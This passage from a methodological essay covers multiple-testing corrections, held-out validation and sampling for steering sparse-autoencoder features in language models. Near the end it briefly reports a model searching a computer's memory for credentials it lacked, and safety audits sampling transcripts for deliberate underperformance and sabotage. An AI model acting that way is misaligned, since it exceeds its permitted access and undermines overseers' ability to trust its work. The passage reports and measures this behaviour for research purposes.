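Both corrections rely on p-values of around one in a million, which are accurate only if the model of chance behind them is accurate. Suppose the 20 prompts happen to elicit more doubt than usual, so the unsteered rate is 15% instead of 10%. The expected number of inert features that reach 11 then rises from 0.012 to 0.63, because all the features are tested on the same prompts and the higher rate applies to every one.

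A permutation test avoids this problem by estimating chance from the experiment itself. For the steering scan it could work as follows:

1. For every prompt, generate a steered answer with each feature and an equal number of unsteered answers, so that each steered answer has an unsteered partner.
2. Score each feature by its number of doubtful steered answers minus the number among their partners.
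3. Toss a coin for each prompt. If it lands heads, swap the steered and unsteered answers to that prompt for all features at once.
4. Recompute the 16,384 scores and record only the largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new coin tosses, for example 9,999 times.

A feature's corrected p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles whose largest score is at least as high as the feature's real score) / 10,000.

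Brain imaging researchers use this test widely, and *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on analysing diffusion MRI scans, explains the reasoning. A set of tests contains at least one false positive exactly when the largest score among the inert features exceeds the threshold, so the researcher only needs to know how large that maximum gets by chance.

The shuffles account for correlation between features because each swap applies to all of them at once. Bonferroni would count 100 features that share the same lucky answers as 100 separate chances of a false positive. In the shuffles, the scores of those features rise and fall together, so they raise the maximum little more than one feature would.

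The test requires exchangeability. If steering does nothing, swapping all the steered answers to a prompt with all the unsteered ones must leave the probabilities of all outcomes unchanged. The features themselves don't have to be exchangeable. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* makes this point about tests in general. The researcher must generate both sets of answers with the same settings. She also can't save money by comparing all 16,384 features with one unsteered answer per prompt. If that answer were doubtful, a swap would give almost every feature an extra point at once, which can't happen in the real scan when the features are inert.

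*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* includes a test of this kind, though on feature activity and not on steering effects. The researchers compared about 32,000 features between a model's answers to introspective questions and its answers to practical requests. They shuffled the answers between the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. But they shuffled answers individually, even though the answers came from only 40 prompts, with about 100 answers to each. Answers to the same prompt, such as a hundred recipes for tomato soup, have a lot in common, so their feature activity should be similar. Shuffling them separately makes the differences expected by chance look too small. The same problem arises in fMRI, where successive scans of one person resemble each other, so *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* recommends exchanging whole people in group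 studies.

The gain over Bonferroni may be modest. If the features are independent, steering a feature must produce about ten more doubtful answers than not steering, which is no easier than meeting Bonferroni's threshold. If the 16,384 features behaved like 1,000 independent ones, Bonferroni's threshold of 11 would be only one answer too high.

The method is more valuable for analytic choices, where the tests overlap heavily. Mandl recommends a variant called minP, which records the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest score, so it can combine analyses on different scales, such as an LLM judge's grades and a word count. A researcher can run every analysis on her list, report the most favourable, and still give a valid p-value. Mandl describes this protection as weak control, meaning it covers the case where none of the effects is real.

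### Knockoffs

Another way to estimate chance is to give every feature a fake twin. The knockoff method was designed for finding which of many variables predict an outcome, and it controls the FDR without computing any p-values:

1. For each feature, generate a fake version of its activity, called a knockoff, without looking at the outcome. The fakes must imitate the real features so well that swapping any feature with its fake leaves the joint distribution of all the activity unchanged.
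2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from the real and fake features together.
3. Compute *Wⱼ* = |*βⱼ*| − |*β̃ⱼ*|, where *βⱼ* is the model's coefficient for feature *j* and *β̃ⱼ* is the coefficient for its fake.
4. Choose the smallest threshold *t* for which (1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) is at most *q*, and select every feature with *W* ≥ *t*.

A feature that adds no information about the outcome is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least *t* therefore estimates how many useless ones win by at least *t*.

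Enkhbayar applied this to SAE features in November 2025. He ran 4,096 film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset through Pythia-70M and recorded the features in layer 3. His way of making the fakes relies on estimating the correlations among the features. He wanted more sentences than features so that the estimate would be stable, so he used only the 512 most active of the 32,768 features. He then looked for those that help predict whether a sentence is positive. With a target FDR of 10%, the method selected 129, of which about 13 could be expected to be false.

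Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features he examined carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% claim doesn't follow, because the method limits false selections but not missed features. It also tests whether a feature adds information about sentiment *given all the others*. If two features both respond to praise, each makes the other redundant, and the method may select neither.

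His own figures suggest that his selection missed some useful features. Of the 512 features, 332 beat their fakes and at most 180 lost. If useless features win half the time and useful ones always win, a crude estimate is that at least about 150 features were useful, give or take 20.

The 10% guarantee also may not hold. Enkhbayar drew the fakes from a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve) with roughly the same correlations as the real features. But SAE features are never negative and are typically zero on most inputs. One of his top features was active on only 5% of the sentences, while a Gaussian fake is nonzero on all of them. Swapping a real feature with its fake would be easy to notice, so the condition in step 1 fails and the true FDR could be above or below 10%. He could check this by keeping the real feature activity, generating artificial labels from a few known features,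 and counting how many other features the method selects.

Two other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Selected features had an average *W* 5.4 times the average size of *W* among the rest. Enkhbayar calls a ratio of two to three meaningful, but selecting the top quarter of normally distributed noise already gives a ratio of about 2. He also reports 77.4% accuracy for a classifier, measured on the sentences used to train it. In the main text he describes a classifier that used all the real and fake features, but in a figure caption he attributes the same accuracy to the selected features alone.

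Enkhbayar's experiment involves no intervention. He acknowledges that a feature can be statistically associated with the label without having a causal role, and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

### From corrected associations to corrected interventions

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind, and it failed on 61. They compared the activity of 24,576 features between failures and successes, using Holm's correction. This is a slightly more lenient form of Bonferroni that divides *α* by *m* for the smallest p-value, by *m* − 1 for the next, and so on.

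After correction, 146 features were significant. The strongest, labeled as relating to cryptographic keys, was on average 56 times as active in failures as in successes. It was active on the 45 prompts in which John hands over "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of them.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the feature was disrupting the task, but when they ablated it on the 45 prompts, the number of correct answers fell from three to two. They also repeated the scan on newly generated prompts. Failure rates on the keys prompts were high in all five runs, from 75% to 93%, but this feature ranked first in only one. When they excluded the keys prompts, only five features passed the correction, although the test had much less power with just 19 failures left.

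Holm's correction worked as intended here. The association between the feature and failure was real, but it would have been a mistake to infer that the feature caused failure. In a similar example from Guo and colleagues, 39 features passed a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for association, but removing the top-ranked one barely changed the probability of "Turkish".

Applying the correction to the intervention effects avoids this gap, and a few researchers did so in 2026. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* is the closest to a feature scan. He ablated each of 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task and measured the evidence that the model depends on it. He used e-values, an alternative to p-values that lets a researcher stop at any sample size, with a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that is valid under any dependence between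 the tests. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) proves this briefly.

At a target FDR of 5%, six of the 89 features passed, and published labels for five of the six fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs selected none of the 89 on the same data, but the results don't conflict because the two methods test different claims. On artificial data with known answers, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs. It recovered features in proportion to the size of their effects, so it was more likely to miss weaker ones.

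Other teams have corrected smaller sets of interventions. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports three kinds of intervention on six models, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 18 tests. Fourteen tests remained significant at 5%. Five of those had corrected p-values below one in a trillion, so correcting for many more tests would have made little difference to them.

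*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) used the same correction when testing several layers, and also compared steering with random noise of equal size. The steering comparison pooled counts from all runs and categories, which treats every count as independent. If outcomes within a run resemble each other, the p-values are too small before correction, and Benjamini-Hochberg can't fix them.

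None of these studies corrects a steering scan of a whole dictionary.

### The tests nobody counted

A correction covers only the tests the researcher counts in *m*. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, which gives advice on combining brain imaging data from many groups, recommends counting every brain region, type of measurement and hypothesis. For a steering scan, that means counting the coefficients, token positions and metrics as well as the features.

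Researchers differ on which tests they include in a correction. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports 153 tests across 37 analyses and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the 95 it classes as confirmatory. The paper is unusually open in reporting both numbers.

With enough prompts, a generous count of the tests makes real effects only a little harder to detect. The Eiffel Tower menu had 576 combinations of settings, not counting the choice of feature. Trying each combination on 16,384 features gives 9.4 million tests. If each test had the same chance distribution as in the running example, the Bonferroni threshold with 200 prompts would rise from 42 doubtful answers to 49. A feature with a true rate of 30% doubtful answers would still pass about 96% of the time.

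This generous count also covers forking paths, because it includes the analyses the researcher might have run, and the Bonferroni correction is valid whichever she picks. But a complete list is hard to write. She may not remember rewording three prompts after a disappointing first batch, or realise that she would have redefined "doubt" if the answers had only been polite. If she makes the list after seeing the results, she will tend to omit options she never needed to consider.

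Researchers may not notice some of the choices they make. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of ablating each of a model's 144 attention heads. The natural way to write the code sets part of the attention layer's output to zero, but by that point the layer has already mixed the heads together. The correct version intervenes just before the mixing. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A correction for 144 tests could not have shown which list was correct.

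## Do held-out prompts bound the risk?

A researcher who can't list everything she tried can still test her final choice on prompts she didn't use in the search. She randomly divides her prompts into selection prompts, on which she can try anything, and held-out prompts, which she sets aside. Once she has chosen a feature, layer, coefficient and scoring method, she runs that one experiment on the held-out prompts and reports the result, whatever it is.

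### Why one fresh test needs no correction

Suppose the search ends with feature *j*. If *j* is inert, a test at level *α* on the held-out prompts passes it with probability at most *α*. This is true of every possible *j*, and it remains true of the one the researcher picked because the held-out answers didn't influence her choice. The bound is the same whether she searched 16,384 candidates or 2.56 million, so she doesn't need to know the number.

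In the running example, the best inert feature typically produces doubt on nine of the 20 selection prompts because of the winner's curse. On 100 held-out prompts, it should produce about ten doubtful answers, the same as no steering. A test at the 0.05 level requires at least 16, which an inert feature reaches 4% of the time. A feature that raises the rate to 30% almost always reaches it.

Testing on held-out prompts reduces the risk of a false claim, but it doesn't improve the search for real features. In the blind scan with ten real features, the top scorer is about as likely to be inert as real, so a researcher who tests only that one will often be testing an inert feature. She does better to test all of the roughly 190 features that score six or more, about six of which are real. If she tests them on the same 100 held-out prompts, she needs a Bonferroni correction for only 190 tests,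 which sets the threshold at 23. Each real feature on the shortlist then passes about 95% of the time, so she finds five or six of the ten real features using about 347,000 answers. Testing every feature on 100 prompts with the full correction would find about eight, but would take 1.6 million answers.

### How many held-out prompts are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality, rearranged, gives a sample size that Asiaee recommends for planning. To put the measured average within *ε* of the true one with probability at least 1 − *δ*, use

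*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 prompts. A margin of 10 points needs 185. The difference in score between steered and unsteered answers to the same prompt can be anywhere from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score, so estimating the average difference to within 5 points takes about 2,950 prompts.

The rule is cautious because it assumes nothing about the scores except their range. For a rate near 10%, the normal approximation requires only about 140 prompts. Both calculations require independent prompts from the population the claim is about, so 738 answers to ten prompts are not enough. Both also require the researcher to fix *n* before seeing the scores.

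### How AxBench splits its instructions

*AxBench* holds out very few prompts per concept. For each of 500 concepts, it draws ten instructions from a public collection and generates an answer to each at 14 steering factors. The steering coefficient is the factor times the feature's highest recorded activation. *AxBench* uses five of the instructions to choose the best factor and the other five to compute the score. Prompting and fine-tuning have no factor to choose, so it scores one answer per test instruction, which gives every method the same number of observations.

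With five scores, Hoeffding's margin is 61% of the scale in either direction, so the result for any single concept is very unreliable. The benchmark compares averages over 500 concepts, which are much more reliable.

Splitting removes the upward bias from picking the best of 14 factors, but a smaller downward bias remains. Scores on five instructions are noisy, so the factor chosen from them will often be worse than the best available one. This lowers the scores of steering methods but not of prompting. It probably explains little of the overall gap, since prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2 and steering with SAE features averaged 0.165.

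### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

The argument for splitting fails if the held-out prompts aren't really new. Prompts often come in families, such as pairs, paraphrases or fillings of one template, and a random split by row puts members of the same family on both sides. The clearest measurements of this effect come from experiments on probes, not interventions.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects two probes from its first version. One predicted which of two replies people preferred. For each pair, its data included both the difference between the replies' activations and the exact negative of that difference, so many test rows were negatives of training rows. This probe scored 84.5%. The other probe evaluated one reply at a time, but for 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data. Paired replies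 share a conversation but have opposite labels, so this probe scored 21.75%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

A leak can therefore raise or lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports the same effect with paired examples. At layer 8, a probe's held-out accuracy was 0.244 when the researchers split the data by row and 0.56 when they kept pairs together. Anyone who used the row-split score to choose a layer for steering would have been badly misled.

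Exact duplicates shared between training and test data are worse. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes came close to a perfect AUROC of 1.0 (0.5 is chance) even on control data designed to contain no signal. Some activation vectors were bit-for-bit identical and appeared in both the training and test data. Putting all copies of a vector in the same split removed the leak.

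Sharing templates between training and test prompts does not always distort results. When *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) kept all variants of a problem on the same side of the train/test split, the AUROC of its error-detecting probes changed by at most 0.003 in any of five models.

*PRISM* (2026) describes a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem published in 2025 to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. In the released code, 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in the training data, and 676 of the 1,370 test examples had their paired example there. A classifier that only counted words in the same sentences scored 96.5% with these leaks and 96.0% without them, compared with 95.1% for the probe. The leaks may have inflated the probe's score, but even without them, a classifier could score well on this test by looking for words such as "hypothetical".

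*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* advises splitting the data by whatever unit generated the rows, then checking that no unit appears on both sides. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) does this with templates. Its sentences come from 340 contexts, each with a pair that differs only in a demographic term. All sentences from one context stay on the same side, which keeps pairs together, and a second model paraphrases some of the sentences as a further check.

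In steering, unlike probing, even an exact copy of a prompt gets a freshly sampled answer, so luck in the sampling doesn't carry over from the selection prompts to the held-out prompts, but luck in the choice of prompts does. In a hypothetical case, every feature doubles the rate of doubt to 20% on a random half of all templates and eliminates doubt on the rest, for an average of 10%. If the 20 selection prompts come from only four templates, about 1,000 of the 16,384 features will happen to double the rate on all four, and the scan will very likely select one of them. On 100 new prompts from those four templates, that feature will produce about 20 doubtful answers and pass the threshold of 16 in 87% of attempts. On prompts from 100 new templates, it will produce only about ten.

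### Claims wider than the template

The feature in that example does raise doubt on those four templates, and the held-out test correctly shows this, but it doesn't show that the feature raises doubt in general. Testing that broader claim requires holding out whole templates, or preferably whole topics. A researcher who found her feature on medical questions might test it on questions about law and travel.

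A held-out test can mislead even when related prompts are grouped correctly, because the two classes of prompt may differ in some irrelevant way throughout the data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that simple word counts predicted the labels of its held-out examples with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 for shuffled labels, although the researchers had kept each prompt's variants together. Any direction that tracks the prompts' format or source would do well on such data, so a high score is weak evidence that a direction represents the intended concept.

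*The Knowing-Saying Gap* includes a harder test. The researchers trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth, leaving out each type in turn, and the probes still detected the omitted type. Steering studies can use the same design by leaving out one kind of request at a time, but this protects only against differences the researcher thought to vary.

### Changing the judge after seeing the answers

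Holding out prompts doesn't help if the researcher adjusts the scoring to suit the held-out answers. Suppose the threshold is 16 doubtful answers out of 100, and the judge finds 12. The researcher reads the other 88, notices that several begin with "It depends", and rewrites the judge's instructions to count those as doubtful. The total rises to 18, which passes the threshold.

The new instructions may well be better, but she looked for doubt the judge had missed only because the first result disappointed her. She probably wouldn't have checked whether the judge was counting too much doubt if the result had been a success. Rescoring the unsteered answers with the same judge reduces the bias, but the rewritten rule still favours phrases that happened to be common among the steered answers. She should develop the judge on answers to the selection prompts, where she can correct it as often as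 she likes, and freeze its model version, instructions and cutoff before generating any held-out answers.

### Going back after a failure

Researchers may also be tempted to try another feature on the same held-out prompts when the first one fails, which turns those prompts into a second set of selection prompts. Each inert feature has a 4% chance of reaching 16. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one inert feature passes is about 33% after ten attempts and 50% after 17.

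She can plan for this by raising the threshold. With five attempts at the 0.01 level, it rises only from 16 to 19, which a feature with a true rate of 30% would still almost always reach. The correction is valid if she stops at the first success and learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. Every attempt before the next one must then have failed, so she could have written down the whole sequence of features in advance. The correction is no longer valid if she uses the failed answers to choose the next feature.

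In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this reasoning: the fewer distinct histories the held-out data could have produced, the less an analyst can overfit to that data. They also simulated unrestricted reuse, with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation also appeared in the held-out data, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, although any classifier's true accuracy was 50%.

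Each attribute had passed a check on held-out data, but chance had slightly inflated each result, and these small inflations added up when the classifier combined 500 attributes. A researcher would make the same mistake if she tested hundreds of steering vectors on her held-out prompts, added together those that seemed to help, and measured the combination on the same prompts. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation and resampling would not have prevented this error.

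Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) connects this problem to Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths.

### The reusable holdout

The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose is an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. She may study the training data freely, but she can query the held-out data only through the algorithm:

1. She submits a quantity she wants to check, such as the average score of a feature.
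2. The algorithm computes that average on both sets of data.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, plus some random noise, it returns the average from the training data.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With Thresholdout, an analyst whose results hold up on the held-out data learns only that they hold up. If they don't, noise hides the details of individual held-out examples. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting to the held-out data. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

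The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, emphasises that the number of bad hypotheses the original method can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size.

The constants make the guarantee impractical for steering. Under the formula in the proof, answering 100 questions to within 10 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of one, requires about 1.4 million held-out prompts. Drawing a fresh set for every question would achieve the same accuracy with 41,500 prompts in total. Dwork and colleagues say that their formal settings are not meant for direct use, and looser ones worked well in their own experiments. Still, new prompts are usually easy to get in interpretability, so the reusable holdout makes more sense where new data is hard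 to get, as with a fixed benchmark or examples that experts labelled by hand.

### Did reusing test sets harm machine learning?

Image classification provides a natural experiment because thousands of researchers tuned models against the same few test sets for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible. On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

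The details of this drop don't fit the damage that tuning was predicted to cause. Later models had more tuning behind them, so they should have lost the most accuracy if tuning had fitted them to quirks of the old images, but they lost the least. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues recovered almost the original ImageNet accuracies by using only the easiest of their new images, so they attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

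A controlled experiment from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and picked the best of 30 random settings using either separate validation data or the test set itself. Picking on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 cases, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model was tuned on the test set in the same way, the only changes in the rankings were two swaps between nearly equal neighbours.

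Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that protection against the risks of reusing a test set can weaken when a benchmark has several criteria. A standard explanation for the mild damage from reuse is that developers react only to clear improvements over the current best, so they learn little about the test set. With several criteria, many more submissions can be "best" at something. With one criterion, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, *k*. In the worst case, a number of criteria proportional to log *k* is enough to raise this to the square root of *k*.

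Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. For each question, a submission used one of two existing models, chosen at random. The attacker then combined the promising submissions by majority vote. When the attacker could see the separate task scores of submissions that no earlier submission had beaten on every task, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When the attacker could see only record overall scores, this happened in 49% of trials. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

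The image-classifier results are only partly reassuring for steering research. Image classifiers differ in real ability, and tuning on the test set raises all their scores by similar amounts, so their ranking holds. But a steering claim usually depends on the size of an effect, or on a comparison with an untuned control. Fregonara and colleagues also tested this kind of uneven comparison. When they gave only one model at a time the advantage of tuning on the test set, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival.

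Steering test sets are also far smaller. If a researcher tries 30 inert features on the same 100 held-out prompts and reports the best, that feature will reach the threshold of 16 about 70% of the time. She also usually sees separate grades for several criteria, such as the concept, the instruction and fluency.

### Declaring what the result is about

Certified Interventional Fidelity, which Asiaee proposed in July 2026, adds two things to a held-out test: an explicit statement of the population, and permission to look at the results while they come in. The researcher first declares three items:

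- the input distribution *D*, from which she draws prompts;
- the intervention distribution *Π*, from which she draws interventions (a single fixed circuit counts as a distribution with one member);
- a score *Y* between 0 and 1.

Her claim is then about one number, *θ*, the average of *Y* over prompts from *D* and interventions from *Π*. If *D* consists of one template, the claim applies only to that template.

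An ordinary confidence interval contains *θ* with probability 1 − *δ* at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the probability that all of them contain *θ* is at least 1 − *δ*. The researcher can therefore check the interval after every answer and stop when she likes. The simulation by Simmons and colleagues showed that doing this with ordinary tests produces many false positives.

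The simplest construction divides the permitted error *δ* among all possible sample sizes. The interval at size *n* gets *δₙ* = 6*δ*/(π²*n*²), and these shares add up to *δ*. Applying Hoeffding's inequality with *δₙ* gives a margin of 0.070 at 2,000 samples, compared with 0.030 for an interval at that one size, because the wider margin allows for checking the results at every sample size.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

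A better construction treats the test as a series of bets. The researcher starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that her steered model expresses doubt in 10% of answers. Each doubtful answer multiplies her capital by 3, and any other answer multiplies it by 7/9. If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1

so the game is fair and she can't expect to profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that her capital *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however long she plays. If the true rate is 30%, she will typically get there after twenty-odd answers.

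Her capital at any point is an e-value, the kind of evidence Khera used in his feature scan. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis, and an e-value of 20 is as strong as a p-value of 0.05. If a first batch of prompts is inconclusive, the researcher can run another and multiply the two e-values, which she can't do with p-values.

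Asiaee bets against every possible value of *θ* in this way and keeps the values against which the capital has not yet reached 1/*δ*. Because the bets adapt to the data, the interval of remaining values narrows quickly when the scores vary little, whereas the width of an interval from Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how much the scores vary.

Asiaee needed 102 samples with betting to certify that the 13-head circuit for completing the "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 small restores more than 0.90 of the original behaviour, compared with 1,875 with the simpler sequence. Part of that gap arises because the simpler sequence corrects inefficiently for repeated looks at the data. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 360 samples if the sample size were fixed beforehand.

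This kind of certificate doesn't show that all 13 heads matter. A circuit of three heads met the same threshold after 110 samples, with an average recovery of 0.964, compared with 0.972 for the full set.

Picking the best of many candidates on the same data still requires a correction, and Asiaee suggests Bonferroni. In the betting version, a feature in a scan of 16,384 features must reach a capital of 327,680 instead of 20. A feature with a true rate of 30% would typically need a little over 80 answers, about four times as many as in a single test. Abandoning features with clearly poor results could save computing time.

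Certified Interventional Fidelity also lets an evaluator look for failures by sampling suspicious interventions more often, with each score weighted to correct for the oversampling so that *θ* stays the same. In Asiaee's comparison, however, plain random sampling needed the fewest samples at the median, both to show that a poor explanation was poor (88, against 118 and 201 for two kinds of targeted sampling) and to certify a good one (1,217, against 3,800 and 1,708).

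### Checking the coverage

Asiaee tested the guarantee by repeating an evaluation 500 times under each of several protocols. In the harshest protocol, the evaluator checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The betting intervals contained the true value in 93.0% to 100% of runs, which Asiaee describes as always at or above the nominal level.

The low figure of 93.0% is consistent with that description because it comes from intervals with a nominal level of 90%, not 95%. Under the same protocol, the 95% intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time and the 99% intervals 99.2%, so the claim is correct. All these runs used one simplified version of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and none tested the intervals after a search for the best of many candidates.

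### When the declared intervention changes

Tests on the same digit network show how much results depend on the declared distribution. Asiaee compared the network with reduced versions that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced some of the units' activations in both networks with those from another image, then checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. The swap probability, *p*, is the chance that a unit's activation is replaced.

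With *p* = 0.1, the best reduced network with 256 units agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 samples were enough to certify agreement above 90%. With *p* = 0.5, its agreement fell to 69%, and no reduced network reached 90%.

The choice of metric mattered only for the more severe interventions. Up to *p* = 0.2, three ways of measuring agreement gave overlapping intervals. In one comparison at *p* = 0.5, Asiaee measured a fidelity of 0.674 by counting matching answers and 0.578 by comparing the full output probabilities, and the intervals did not overlap.

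## What can a random sample of features, prompts and outputs show?

A held-out test can support the claim that one particular feature steers a model towards doubt. To show that features of this kind usually steer the model towards whatever their labels describe, a researcher needs to test a random sample of them, because using more fresh prompts doesn't increase the number of features tested.

Researchers often get the idea for a broader claim from chosen examples. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes how examples such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature led to a hypothesis about steering in general, which Anthropic's researchers then tested more systematically in a study of social biases.

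### Features, prompts and outputs

Researchers can pick examples at three levels, and a hand-picked example hides something different at each.

| What the researcher samples | What a hand-picked example can hide | What a random sample estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Features, from a dictionary or a stated part of it | Features with equally good labels that did nothing | The share of such features that steer the model |
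| Prompts, from a stated population | Prompts on which the effect is absent or reversed | How well the feature works across that population |
| Outputs, from everything the experiment produced | Failed or incoherent answers | What the answers are usually like |

Random sampling requires a list to draw from, such as the index numbers of all 16,384 features, a file of user requests, or the saved outputs of an experiment. The result applies only to what is on the list. Prompts that a researcher writes to suit her feature aren't a random sample of anything, even if she writes 500 of them. The cases from which she estimates a success rate need to be random. Cases that she uses only to find a feature don't, and those in the sign-error study weren't.

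A steering effect found on one prompt can reverse on another, as happened in an experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for the model (a long report on its abilities and safety) describes a coding session in which the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it lacked. Researchers reran the session while steering with a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code". Amplifying the feature made the search less common, because the model more often refused to go on. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misaligned action more common. The confidence intervals in the published graph come from repeated runs of one session, so they can't show that the direction of the effect varies between sessions.

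One successful output printed in a paper is compatible with almost any success rate above zero. If a feature works in 5% of answers, a researcher who reads 100 of them has a 99% chance of finding at least one success to print. If she instead draws five outputs at random and all five are successes, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

### How much can a small sample rule out?

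Suppose a researcher draws 30 features at random from those with clear labels, tests each on many prompts, and finds that all 30 steer the model as labeled. If a share *p* of such features fail, the chance of seeing no failures in the sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

Her perfect result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size.

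Safety audits use the same arithmetic with larger samples. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. A second model graded them for signs of deliberate underperformance, and researchers reviewed the transcripts it flagged and found no explicit cases, so the upper limit on the rate is about 0.3%. Anthropic also reran 9,000 randomly sampled coding requests and found no sabotage, for a limit of about one in 3,000.

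Both limits apply only to misbehaviour the checks would have caught. The 1,000 transcripts came from two partly trained versions, the final version, and a version without the usual safeguards. If 250 came from the final version, the limit for that version alone would be about 1.2%.

When a sample contains both successes and failures, the true rate could be higher or lower than the observed one. If 12 of 50 random features steer the model as labeled, the estimate is 24%, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 13% to 38%. If the true rate were 13%, a sample of 50 would contain 12 or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 38%, 12 or fewer would be about as rare. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the interval's width, so 48 successes among 200 features would give an interval of about 18% to 31%.

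The sample size in this calculation is the number of features, so it stays at 50 even if steering each feature on 200 prompts produces 10,000 answers. The extra prompts do reduce mistakes about individual features, and those mistakes can distort the estimate. In the running example, a threshold of six out of 20 misses 42% of features with a true rate of 30%. If 20% of the features worked, only about 13% would pass, including a few inert ones, and the researcher would underestimate how common working features are.

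### Rare features and single features

Simple random sampling is a poor way to study anything rare. Suppose ten of the 16,384 features control doubt. A random sample of 100 features has a 94% chance of missing all ten, and an even chance of including at least one would require a sample of about 1,100. Similarly, if medical questions make up 1% of requests, a random sample of 100 requests has a 37% chance of containing none.

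Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the list into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. The researcher might put the 40 features whose labels mention doubt in one stratum and the remaining 16,344 in another. Suppose she tests all 40 and eight work, then tests a random 300 of the rest and none work. The success rate is 20% in the first stratum. In the second it could still be as high as 1%, or about 160 features, which is far more than the eight she found.

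She has to weight each stratum by its size to describe the whole dictionary. Eight of the 340 features she tested (2.4%) work, but the weighted estimate for the dictionary is eight in 16,384 (0.05%).

*From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (Zhu, 2026) includes a stratified sample that would mislead anyone who ignored the weights. Zhu studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model that sends each token through six of its many "expert" subnetworks and adds up their outputs. Computers round the running total, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. At one layer, Zhu tried all 720 orders on a Chinese prompt meaning "A friend phoned yesterday". Under one method of rounding, the orders fell into 360 classes. The model's story continued with layoffs in 202 classes, hiring in 113, and something else in 45.

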